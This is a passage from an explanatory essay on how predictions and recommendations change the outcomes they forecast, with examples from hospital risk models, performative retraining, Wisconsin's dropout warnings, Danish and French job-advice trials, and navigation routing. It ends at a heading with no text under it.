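AUC after = (70/95 + 75/105)/2 ≈ 0.73

Withdrawing treatment from the patients with the worse outlook worsened it further, which made the two groups easier to tell apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than expected.

The opposite policy, treating only fast-growing tumours, would have halved the use of radiotherapy without causing any more deaths. To discover this, the hospital needed to know how much radiotherapy changed each group's chances of survival, which its records could not show because they contained no untreated patients. Most prediction models have a version of this problem. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers usually train these models on records that include some patients who had already received the treatment in question.

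The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use forecasts in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. The treatment may well be futile for these patients, but the score's accuracy is not evidence that it is.

### When higher accuracy means harm

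Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some models harm patients while their AUC rises or stays the same. Their theorem covers one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and two groups of patients. It assumes that the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, that it now treats only one of the two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

Part of the proof shows that the AUC cannot fall if the hospital treats the patients with the higher predicted chance of some outcome and the treatment never makes that outcome less likely in either group. This is true however well or badly the model performed on old records, so testing it on more old records gives no protection.

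Because only one group's treatment changes, a change in the AUC shows whether that group's results moved towards or away from the other group's. Whether the move is good depends on which group's treatment changed.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
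| Patients with a poor outlook | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The first row shows the radiotherapy hospital, where patients with a poor outlook lost their treatment, so a wider gap means they did worse. In the second row, patients with a good outlook gain a treatment, and a wider gap means it helped them.

In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1, even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. But real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and their patients fall into more than two groups. Nobody has shown that the table holds in those conditions, so it is more useful as a warning against relying on the AUC than as a tool for diagnosing harm.

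Calibration is a different measure of accuracy. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. Checking calibration would have exposed the problem at the radiotherapy hospital, where only 25% of those patients survived under the new policy. However, staff might conclude that the model had been too optimistic and lower its forecast to 25%. Comparing the old survival rate with the new one also has the same weakness as the before-and-after comparisons in the Millennium Villages.

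Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated in use, then in each group either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference to the outcome. They call such a model useless for treatment decisions, which is slightly too strong because outcomes other than the one forecast may matter too. If the hospital had stopped treatment only for the slow-growing tumours, the forecasts would have stayed perfectly calibrated, and 100 patients would have avoided the side effects.

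### Warnings that look like false alarms

The last row of the table describes most early-warning systems, which direct extra help to people at high risk. If the help works, it prevents the outcome the system predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If doctors respond to a warning with fluids and a steroid, and these keep the patient's blood pressure up, the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

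Suppose that, without treatment, blood pressure would collapse in 30 of 100 patients who get a warning and 10 of 100 who don't. Treating the patients with warnings cuts their collapses to 10. Total collapses halve, from 40 to 20, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Ninety of the 100 warnings now look like false alarms. Treatment prevented a collapse in 20 of those patients and the other 70 were never going to collapse, but nobody can tell which are which.

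A hospital might then abandon a system that was preventing half of all collapses. In a 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect may partly explain some poor results for systems already in use. They cite an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Successful alerts could explain figures like these only if they had prevented a great many cases outright. The model was more likely poor, but the accuracy figures alone cannot prove it.

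Randomization can separate the two explanations. If the hospital in the example hid the warnings for a random half of high-risk patients, 30% of that half would collapse, compared with 10% of the other half. The 30% rate shows that the warnings were accurate, and the difference shows that they helped. The time to do this is when the system is new, before there is good evidence that the warnings work.

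Balcarcel and colleagues and van Amsterdam and colleagues both favour trials that give the model to a random selection of clinicians, teams or hospitals. Balcarcel and colleagues add that such trials can take years, and patients and treatments may change in that time. Their main alternative is to predict each patient's outcome under each possible treatment. This gives doctors the comparison they need, but when the predictions come from ordinary records, it requires overlap and a record of every confounder, as the sepsis policies did.

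### Retraining on outcomes that the model has changed

Developers usually respond to falling accuracy by retraining the model on newer records. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out where this leads. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears once people act on that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the distribution is the same whichever model is in use. If it isn't, the error that matters is the performative risk, which is the model's error on the data that it helps to produce:

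PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ).

Here ℓ is the loss, such as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. There are then two ways for a model to be "best":

- A model is **stable** if no other model would have a lower error on the data that it produces. Retraining it gives the same model back.
- A model is **optimal** if it has the lowest performative risk of all, when each model is judged on the data that it produces itself.

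Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, but the same arithmetic applies to a school. Suppose that 70% of the stronger half of pupils would pass an exam if teachers had no forecasts. Teachers encourage pupils with good forecasts, which raises the pass rate by 0.2 points for every point the forecast is above 50%. A model trained on the old results predicts 70%, so 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 74% pass. Retrained on those results, it predicts 74%, and 74.8% pass.

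| Model | Forecast for stronger pupils | Pass rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Retrained once | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| Retrained twice | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.1877 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's forecast is almost 7 points too high, but the exaggeration leads more pupils to pass, and a pass rate further from 50% is easier to predict. If the weaker half of pupils are a mirror image, with 30% passing when there are no forecasts, the model forecasts 16.7% for them. Teachers then lose hope and only 23.3% pass, so the model gains accuracy partly by causing more of them to fail.

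"Optimal" therefore describes accuracy, not benefit, and the same is true at the radiotherapy hospital. Suppose it treats anyone whose predicted survival is above 50%. The first model predicts 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they go untreated and 25% survive. The retrained model predicts 25% for them. The hospital treats the same people as before, and the forecasts now match the results exactly, so the model is stable. It is also optimal, because its average squared error is 0.199 and any model that led the hospital to treat fast-growing tumours would have an error of at least 0.23. Neither retraining nor searching for the most accurate model would restore treatment for these patients.

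Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar loop in intensive care. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that does the work of failing lungs, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A model predicts 9% for patients with lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they stop receiving ECMO and die. Retrained on those deaths, the model predicts 0% for the next such patient. ECMO may have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital can't learn that from its records.

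Some patients in this position would have died whatever the forecast. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it happens, as when a patient who would have died on life support dies without it. The two kinds look the same in the records, so doctors cannot learn from them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that developers give less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and look for patients who were treated despite a poor forecast. Those patients are valuable evidence, although doctors may have treated them because they seemed stronger than their forecasts implied.

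Retraining may also never produce a stable model. Suppose a warning always leads staff to prevent a collapse that would otherwise be certain. If the model predicts a collapse, none occurs, so the retrained model predicts none. Staff then do nothing, the patients collapse, and the next version predicts a collapse again. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar alternating sequence (1, 0, 1, 0 and so on) to show that a stable model need not exist. The optimal forecast in their example is 50%, from which staff would learn nothing.

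They prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if two conditions hold. The loss must be smooth and curve upwards everywhere, as squared error does in simple models, and a small change in the model must cause only a small change in the data. Retraining converges when ε < γ/β, where ε is the largest change in the data per unit of change in the model, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves. Each round of retraining shrinks the distance from the stable model by a factor of at least γ/(εβ). In the exam example, the distance shrinks fivefold each round, from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2. When ε is small, the stable and optimal models are also close together. A strict cutoff for treatment can break the second condition, because a tiny change in a forecast may change a patient's care completely.

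Recent surveys show that much of this remains theory. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it once on the data its use produces. To confirm that it is optimal, they would have to know how people would respond to every other model. The basic theory also assumes that people's responses to a model don't depend on the models they used before. This is doubtful for doctors or teachers who have learned to distrust earlier models.

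Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, reviewed 84 works and found no practical method for judging how serious the problem is in a particular case. They propose rating a system by how strongly its forecasts influence outcomes and how much is at stake. They also report that researchers disagree about whether to correct for a forecast's influence or use it to bring about better outcomes. The review cites the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who finds both approaches unsatisfactory because the first may give up real benefits and the second may make forecasts less credible.

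### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

When schools predict that a pupil will drop out, they want the prediction to be wrong. Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools received a list of pupils with each name marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate risk or red for high risk.

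*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with almost a decade of data. The system estimated the chance that pupils in grades 5 to 8, aged about 10 to 14, would graduate on time. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil and school, including test scores, family income and race. It labelled about 11% of pupils high-risk and 6% moderate-risk. The department recommended helping high-risk pupils first but did not require it. High-school counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new pupils to look at.

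It takes years to find out whether an eighth-grader graduates. The model that scored eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because those were the latest whose graduation results were known. If the warnings had changed what happened to pupils, the change would have taken about five years to begin appearing in the model's training data.

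The forecasts ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. Among roughly 215,000 eighth-graders, nearly 97% of those in the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% in the moderate group and fewer than 70% in the high-risk group. But the predicted chances of graduating were too low, especially for White pupils. About 80% of White pupils with a score near 0.35 graduated, while non-White pupils with the same graduation rate had scores near 0.6. A school that worked up the list from the lowest score would therefore have helped White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally likely to drop out.

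We cannot tell from these figures whether the warnings worked. The AUC fell from an early estimate of 0.86 to 0.80, and successful warnings might cause such a fall. But models often do worse on new data, and a rough calculation from the three risk groups suggests that raising the high-risk group's graduation rate by 5 percentage points would lower the AUC by only about 0.02.

### Pupils on either side of the cutoff

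Perdomo and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity to estimate the effect of the labels. The department labelled a pupil high-risk if the pupil's score plus an error margin of about 0.03 was below 0.785. A pupil with a score of 0.754 was therefore labelled high-risk, and a pupil with 0.756 moderate-risk. Pupils just above and just below the cutoff are almost identical on average, so a jump in graduation rates there is probably an effect of the label.

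The researchers looked at pupils within 0.01 of each cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. Pupils with higher scores graduate slightly more often anyway, so the researchers fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

| Change of label | Pupils compared | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
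|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |

The method assumes that nothing else changes suddenly at the cutoff. This is plausible because neither pupils nor teachers could precisely control a score built from so many facts. The results were similar for other ranges of scores around the cutoff and for particular groups of pupils, such as those from poor families.

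An increase of 4.8 points would be valuable, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. If it applied to every high-risk pupil, roughly 340 more pupils in each year group would graduate on time. But the true effect could be zero. Judging by the interval, the effect would have had to be about 10 points or more for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting 4.8 points would take about four times as many pupils near the cutoff. Because even a statewide system has few pupils within 0.01 of the cutoff, that would mean some 16 year groups instead of four.

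The comparison also measures only the effect of the label. If counsellors looked at the scores and ignored the colours, they would have treated pupils on either side of the cutoff alike, and the comparison would miss any benefit of the scores. Perdomo and colleagues looked for such effects with a separate test, but it also could not rule out that the system had no effect. The estimate could also be too high if counsellors helped high-risk pupils by spending less time on those just above the cutoff. And it is weak evidence about pupils far below the cutoff, who needed help most.

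### Choosing schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average test scores. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils. Of the 11% whom the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% whom the school-level model rated most at risk.

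They argue that this difference hardly matters. If extra help raises any pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it produces the same number of extra graduates in either group, because both groups have plenty of room to improve. Individual accuracy would matter only if the cheaper model often chose pupils who were almost certain to graduate anyway, which it did not do.

The argument depends on help raising every pupil's chance of graduating on time by the same number of percentage points. Suppose instead that help works for one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise fail to graduate on time. Among 1,000 pupils chosen by the full model, 390 would not graduate on time without help, and help works for about 49 of them. Among 1,000 chosen by the school-level model, it works for 40. But the pupils chosen by the school-level model had better attendance and test scores, so they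 may have been easier to help. The Wisconsin data don't show which pupils would benefit most, so they can't settle this.

A school-level approach also misses struggling pupils at good schools. About 10% of the pupils in the test had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were not selected by the school-level one. But unlike a list of individual pupils, the school-level approach can help a state decide where to spend money on smaller classes or better buildings. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that using data on whole schools is "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". The researchers warn that the approach may not work in places like New York City, because it relies on rich and poor pupils mostly attending different schools, as they do in Wisconsin.

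### Why accurate warnings changed so little

As with the AI tool in the Kenyan clinics, a warning can help only if it changes what people do and that change improves the outcome. Suppose a high-risk label leads to extra help for one in five of the pupils who receive it, and that help raises their chance of graduating by 10 percentage points. The label's average effect on labelled pupils is then only 2 points, however accurate the forecast is.

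Both steps were probably weak in Wisconsin. A high-risk label could lead to counselling or tutoring, but the help could vary by school. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools lacked the guidance and resources to turn a forecast into effective help. Lack of interest is a less likely explanation, because about two-thirds of districts used the system regularly and the effect was still unclear when the researchers left out districts that did not log on. Schools with many dropouts also hardly needed software to know they had a problem. The researchers think the main obstacle is finding help that reliably works, rather than identifying the pupils who need it.

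Randomized trials of similar systems support this conclusion. Perdomo and colleagues cite a trial in 73 Midwestern schools, where early warnings slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but did not affect suspensions or the share of pupils with low grades. The schools found the system hard to put into practice. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to measure the full effect on graduation.

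By contrast, Liu and colleagues report that data-assisted advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University. The programme combined information about students with people whose job was to act on it. The trial tested the two together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed, and university students may respond differently from 14-year-olds. Replacing a forecast with a specific recommendation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In a large pilot study that Liu and colleagues also describe, caseworkers received software recommendations on which programme would most help each jobseeker, and largely ignored them.

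## Job-search advice in Denmark: when many people follow the same recommendation

In March 2019, Denmark's public employment service began giving job seekers personal advice on a website that everyone on unemployment benefits must visit at least once a week. Some people saw suggestions for other occupations, such as "chef" or "kitchen staff" for a canteen manager. The software based these suggestions on the moves that unemployed people in each occupation had most often made between 2013 and 2016. Others saw how many jobs were open within 50 kilometres in the occupations they had already chosen, and some saw both. A control group saw only general information about the website.

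*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, which covered 92,098 people and followed their earnings for a year. A job that goes to one applicant is no longer open to the others, so the researchers had to deal with the effects of advice on other job seekers. This problem hardly arises when an AI tool advises clinicians, because advice to one clinician in Nairobi has little effect on another clinician's patients.

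Statisticians call it interference when one person's outcome depends on the advice other people received. Each person then has more than two potential outcomes, because the result of following advice may change with who else gets it. Researchers usually simplify this by assuming that the outcome depends only on whether the person received advice and what share of the people around them did.

### A fixed number of jobs

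Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work in a town with 400 vacancies, and employers always fill every vacancy. Advice on writing applications makes a person 1.25 times as likely to get a job as someone without it. If 100 people receive the advice, the chance of finding work without it is

400 / (1.25 × 100 + 900) = 39.0%,

and the chance with it is 1.25 times as high, or 48.8%.

| Job seekers who receive advice | Find work with advice | Find work without advice | All job seekers who find work |
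|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.0% | 40% |
| 100 | 48.8% | 39.0% | 40% |
| 500 | 44.4% | 35.6% | 40% |
| 900 | 40.8% | 32.7% | 40% |
| All 1,000 | 40.0% | – | 40% |

A randomized trial in this town would show a benefit of 8 to 10 percentage points whether it advised 100 people or 900, even though the advice creates no jobs. When 100 people receive it, about nine more of them find work than would have without it, and about nine fewer of the other 900 do.

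Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, but the comparison is still misleading because the advice also changed the results of the people who did not get it. Their results therefore do not show what would have happened if no one had received the advice.

### Randomizing twice

Researchers can measure this effect by randomizing in two stages:

1. They divide the country into areas that are, as far as possible, separate job markets.
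2. They randomly assign each area a share of job seekers to advise. In some areas the share is zero.
3. Within each area, they choose at random which people receive the advice, up to that share.
4. They record the results of everyone, including people in areas with no advice.

Three comparisons then give three different effects:

- The **direct effect** is the difference between people with and without advice in the same area.
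- The **spillover effect** is the difference between people without advice in an area where others receive it and people in areas where nobody does.
- The **total effect** is the difference between the average for everyone in an area with advice and the average in areas without it.

They are related by a simple equation:

total effect = share advised × direct effect + spillover effect.

In the invented town, when half the job seekers receive advice, the direct effect is 8.9 points and the spillover effect is −4.4 points. The total effect is 0.5 × 8.9 − 4.4, which is zero apart from rounding. An ordinary trial in one area measures only the direct effect, but a government deciding whether to pay for the advice needs to know the total effect.

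In Denmark, Altmann and colleagues assigned 10 municipalities to have no job seekers advised, 44 to have 60% advised and 44 to have 90% advised. Because people also apply for jobs in nearby towns, the researchers calculated the share of job seekers advised across each municipality and its neighbours, which ranged from 10% to 91%.

### Results in Denmark

When the researchers ignored the local share, the advice seemed to have little effect. After a year, people who saw the number of vacancies had earned 1.9% more than the control group, and people who saw suggested occupations had no clear gain. The results were very different when the researchers split them by local share.

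| Local share of job seekers with advice | Earnings gain from suggested occupations | Earnings gain from vacancy numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| 50% to 75% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Over 75% | −1.4% | −0.5% |

These are direct effects. Only the two in the top row and the 2.1% are clearly different from zero. Working hours followed the same pattern. People who saw both kinds of advice did no better than people who saw one, perhaps because the suggestions broadened the range of jobs people applied for and the vacancy numbers narrowed it.

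As the local share of job seekers with advice rose, those who had received it lost out. Those without it were not harmed and may have gained slightly. Their earnings rose by about 0.5% for every 10-point increase in the share, although chance could explain that (p = 0.079). Job applications help to explain these results. People with advice applied for jobs with fewer competing applicants when few others had it, but this advantage disappeared when many did, because the software gave similar suggestions to people with similar profiles. Job seekers without advice faced less competition for the jobs that those with advice were not applying for.

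The direct effect can therefore understate or exaggerate a benefit. In the researchers' main model, if half the job seekers in an area receive advice, a person given suggested occupations earns about 9,270 kroner more in a year than if nobody had advice, and a person without advice earns about 3,960 more. The average gain is 6,600 kroner, or 4.5%. Without the uncertain benefit to people who got no advice, it would still be about 3.2%. If everyone receives advice, the gain is only 129 kroner, or 0.1%. This calculation is rough because the model assumes straight-line relationships and combines all three forms of advice when measuring the share of local job seekers who received it.

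There are reasons for caution about the large gains at low shares. The researchers planned no shares between zero and 60%, so almost everyone who received advice in a low-share area lived close to one of the ten municipalities assigned no advice. Suggestions also raised the share of applications that went to the suggested occupations only from 26.5% to about 27.1%, which seems too little to raise earnings by almost 9%. But a placebo test supports the result. Among people who had been unemployed in the same places a year before the trial, earnings had no significant relationship with the share that would later receive advice.

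*Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, by Belot, Kircher and Muller, also found that suggesting occupations to job seekers in the UK had positive effects, which were stronger for people who had been out of work longer. The Danish results don't show how much of that gain would remain if every job seeker used the same tool. Altmann and colleagues propose giving each kind of advice only to those who gain most from it. In low-share areas, suggesting occupations raised working hours about four times as much for people whose own occupations had few vacancies per job seeker as for people whose occupations had many.

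### Career counselling in France

An earlier French trial found that the people harmed were those who had not been offered help. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) studied counselling by private agencies for graduates under 30 who had been out of work for at least six months. The agencies were supposed to meet each person weekly and earned most of their fee only if the person found a job lasting at least six months and stayed employed.

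The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned the areas to offer counselling to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible graduates, then randomly chose which graduates would get the offer. Their main results cover 11,806 people who were not working when the trial began.

After eight months, graduates who had been offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than graduates in the same areas who had not. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have one than graduates in areas with no counselling. Graduates offered counselling were therefore only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job than graduates in areas where nobody had it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

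Part of the reason is that many people turned the offer down. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials on poverty, points out in a 2013 summary that people who declined had no benefit to offset the extra competition. Crépon and colleagues estimated that for every 1,000 people who took part, 36 found stable jobs because of the programme, while 48 of the roughly 2,300 people in the same areas who did not take part missed out on stable jobs. An evaluator who had compared participants only with their neighbours would have reported 57 jobs gained and none lost.

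The net loss of 12 jobs is uncertain because the range of uncertainty includes zero. The result also depends on which jobs are counted. If only fixed-term contracts are counted, the published estimates are about 40 jobs gained and 30 lost per 1,000 participants. Crépon and colleagues had estimated in slides from earlier in 2012 that the gains were about twice the losses, using fixed-term contracts and different data.

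The evidence for spillovers is uneven. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and it came mostly from men, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain. The loss also did not clearly grow with the share of graduates offered counselling, although the example of the invented town implies that it should. But eligible graduates made up only about 19% of young job seekers, so raising the share of them offered counselling from 25% to 75% changed the share among all young job seekers by less than 10 points. Some of the harm may also have fallen on people outside the study.

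The loss was much larger, at 7.7 points, for people who joined the trial in high-unemployment areas as the 2008 recession approached. Elsewhere there was no clear loss. This makes sense if employers with few openings hire the same number of people however well applicants search. By 12 months, the advantage of being offered counselling had disappeared even within the same areas, so the programme seems mainly to have changed who found work first.

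The different forms of help may explain why the harm fell on different people. French counsellors helped graduates compete harder for jobs that their neighbours also wanted, while the Danish website sent users towards jobs that people without advice were less likely to seek. An evaluator therefore can't assume that spillovers always make the estimated direct effect too high.

### Advice about routes

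Drivers who use navigation apps also compete for limited space on the road. Suppose 1,000 people drive to work each morning by one of two routes, and each route takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. At first, 600 people take Route A and 400 take Route B. An app then tells some drivers on Route A to switch, and they all do.

| Drivers told to switch | Time on Route A | Time on Route B | Average time |
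|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 minutes | 28 minutes | 30.4 minutes |
| 50 | 31 minutes | 29 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30.0 minutes |
| 200 | 28 minutes | 32 minutes | 30.4 minutes |
| 500 | 22 minutes | 38 minutes | 36.4 minutes |

Advising 100 drivers gives the best result, but a trial that chose them at random from Route A would find no effect. Drivers who switched and drivers who stayed both take 30 minutes, so comparing them misses the two minutes each of them saved and the two minutes each original Route B driver lost. If 500 drivers switch, their response to the advice makes its forecast of a quicker trip wrong, just as a successful dropout warning prevents the dropout it predicted.

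Good advice can look harmful. Suppose the 1,000 drivers can choose between a ring road that always takes 40 minutes and a city street that takes one minute for every 25 cars on it. Without advice, they will all use the street, because even when full it takes no longer than the ring road. If an app sends 500 of them to the ring road, their trip still takes 40 minutes, while the other 500 now take 20. The average falls from 40 minutes to 30, but the drivers sent to the ring road take twice as long as the others.

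Drivers might not follow such advice. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) cites a proof that recommendations cannot change the traffic pattern that fully informed, selfish drivers would settle into without them, if each car is a negligible part of the traffic. In this example, everyone sent to the ring road would go back to the street. The paper notes that real drivers clearly respond to apps such as Google Maps. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) allowed for drivers who ignore advice. In its simulation, every method of recommending routes produced much shorter travel times than letting drivers choose selfishly.

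Other estimates also come from traffic models. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an estimate that routing everyone for the common good could cut time lost in congestion by up to 30%, or one to three minutes per traveller. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by Google employees, simulated traffic in Salt Lake City during the pandemic and estimated that the app saved its users 6.5% of their travel time on average, and 12.5% when it changed their route. This does not show that total travel time fell, because rerouted cars may slow other drivers.

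Spillovers can also account for the whole benefit to some people. *Mode Recommendation and Dynamic Routing Guidance for Improved Trip Quality* (2026) describes a simulation in which software advised people on how to travel as well as which route to take. The average car trip took 6.2 minutes, compared with 8.8 with route advice alone. People who continued to drive received the same route guidance in both cases, so their improvement came from the changes other travellers made. Trip quality rose on average but fell for 421 travellers.

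A city could measure the total effect on real roads with a switchback experiment, turning an app's rerouting on and off for everyone on randomly chosen days. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) applied the idea to internet traffic, which also slows down when too many people share a link. Using five days of data from an experiment on two comparable links, the researchers showed that alternating days of treatment and control would have measured the total effect accurately. A single switch partway through, which allows only a before-and-after comparison, would have produced false positives for most measures.

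Switchbacks suit traffic because each day's congestion is mostly gone by the next morning, although drivers may remember a route they learned from the app. Switchbacks are unsuitable for advice with slow results because someone who reads career advice on Monday still knows it on Tuesday, and a job offer three months later can't be attributed to either day.

### When an AI system gives everyone the same answer

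Human advisers often disagree, which spreads their clients across different choices. If millions of people consult the same AI system, many may get similar answers. Some of this similarity may remain even if people use different systems. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) compared the routes that four navigation services suggested in Milan. The suggestions overlapped by 48% on average between one pair of places, but by only 13% between another.

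AI agents that choose on people's behalf could make even more similar choices. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents repeatedly chose between two simulated roads. When the researchers replaced a message that included a warning with plain numerical reports, 96% to 100% of the agents moved at once to the road that had been almost empty. The average trip took 94 to 100 minutes in that round, but fell to between 67 and 74 minutes after the agents spread out somewhat. When the researchers instead replaced numerical reports with the message that included a warning, every agent avoided the recommended road in the next round, and trips took 100 minutes.

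The same thing could happen with investments. If an AI adviser recommends a rarely traded share to thousands of people, their purchases will push up the price. Early buyers will show a profit even if the company is worth no more than before, and later buyers will pay more for the same share. The early buyers' results would partly reflect how many others followed the advice.

Giving many people the same advice also makes an adviser's track record less informative. If an adviser tells 10,000 people to retrain as electricians and demand for electricians falls, most of them will do badly for the same reason. An evaluator who treats them as 10,000 independent cases will be far too confident, because together they are little more than a single test of one forecast.

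### How advice can create more matches

Employers don't always fill every vacancy, so the invented town is a worst case. Some jobs stay open because suitable people never hear about them, and advice that directs people to those jobs can increase the total number hired. Employers may also create more jobs when good applicants are easier to find. In the standard economic models that Crépon and colleagues discuss, employers create enough jobs that people who search more effectively don't displace anyone. The French results suggest that this does not hold in a recession.

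Timee, a Japanese platform for one-off shifts, tried to spread demand across its listings. Workers save job listings as favourites and receive a notification when an employer posts a shift. In *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) found that recommending the listings people were most likely to save directed too many workers to popular listings with few shifts. Their alternative showed workers more of the listings whose employers had shifts to fill. In a simulation based on Timee's data, the share of active job seekers who found work in each round rose from 57.6% to 70.0%.

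The researchers then introduced the new system in one prefecture, Aomori, for a month in early 2026 and compared it with neighbouring Iwate. The number of shifts filled rose in Aomori relative to Iwate, but the share of available places filled on active listings did not change detectably, possibly because workers' lists of favourites take longer than a month to build up. The 70.0% is therefore still only simulated. The choice of prefecture was random, but with just one on each side, a local event such as heavy snow could have affected the comparison. Like the estimates for the Millennium Villages, the result depends on the two places otherwise following parallel trends.

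To detect a real increase in employment, researchers have to count all the jobs filled in each area, whoever gets them. Suppose employers in a town with 1,000 job seekers fill 360 of their 400 vacancies, and advice helps them fill 20 more. The share of job seekers who find work rises from 36% to 38%. By the formula used for the Kenyan clinics, detecting that increase requires about 9,100 job seekers in areas with advice and 9,100 in areas without it, if their outcomes are independent.

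But people in the same town share its economy, so their results are not independent. If the correlation between their results (ρ in the formula for the design effect) is 0.005, the design effect is about 6. The study then needs about 55,000 people, or 55 towns, in each group.

A company that already plans to launch an AI adviser town by town could get much of this evidence cheaply by choosing the order at random. The last towns in the order would serve as the comparison until the adviser reached them, so if a job search typically takes six months, they would have to wait at least that long.

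## Job training paid by results: how outcome measures reward the choice of easy cases

The private agencies in the French counselling trial earned most of their fee only if a client found a lasting job. An adviser with such a contract can earn more by giving better help or by taking on clients who need less of it. Economists call this choice of easy cases risk selection, or cream-skimming.

Suppose one careers adviser takes clients who have an 80% chance of finding work on their own, and raises that chance by 5 percentage points. Another takes clients with a 50% chance and raises it by 15 points. Both advisers earn $1,000 for each client who finds a job.

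| Per 100 clients | Would find work anyway | Find work with advice | Extra jobs | Total fee | Fee per extra job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser with easy clients | 80 | 85 | 5 | $85,000 | $17,000 |
| Adviser with hard clients | 50 | 65 | 15 | $65,000 | $4,333 |

The adviser with easy clients does a third as much good and earns $20,000 more.

### Rewards for quick results

The United States ran a large training programme on a similar principle. The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded more than 600 local centres, which offered people on low incomes classes, subsidised work and help with job searches. States rewarded centres based on participants' employment rate and wages, measured either when participants left the programme or 13 weeks later. The rewards could increase a successful centre's budget by as much as 20% to 30%, but the centre could not use the money for staff bonuses.

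The programme aimed to raise people's long-term earnings above what they would have been without training. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, explain that governments instead reward outcomes that are easier to measure, such as whether someone has a job, which they can check with a phone call. Estimating the long-term effect takes years and costs a lot, and people dispute the methods.

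The Act also directed centres to serve "those who can benefit from, and are most in need of," training. These may be different people, and a reward for placements does not clearly favour either group. Most of the variation in participants' results seems to come from differences in how they would have done without the programme.

### Whom the centres admitted

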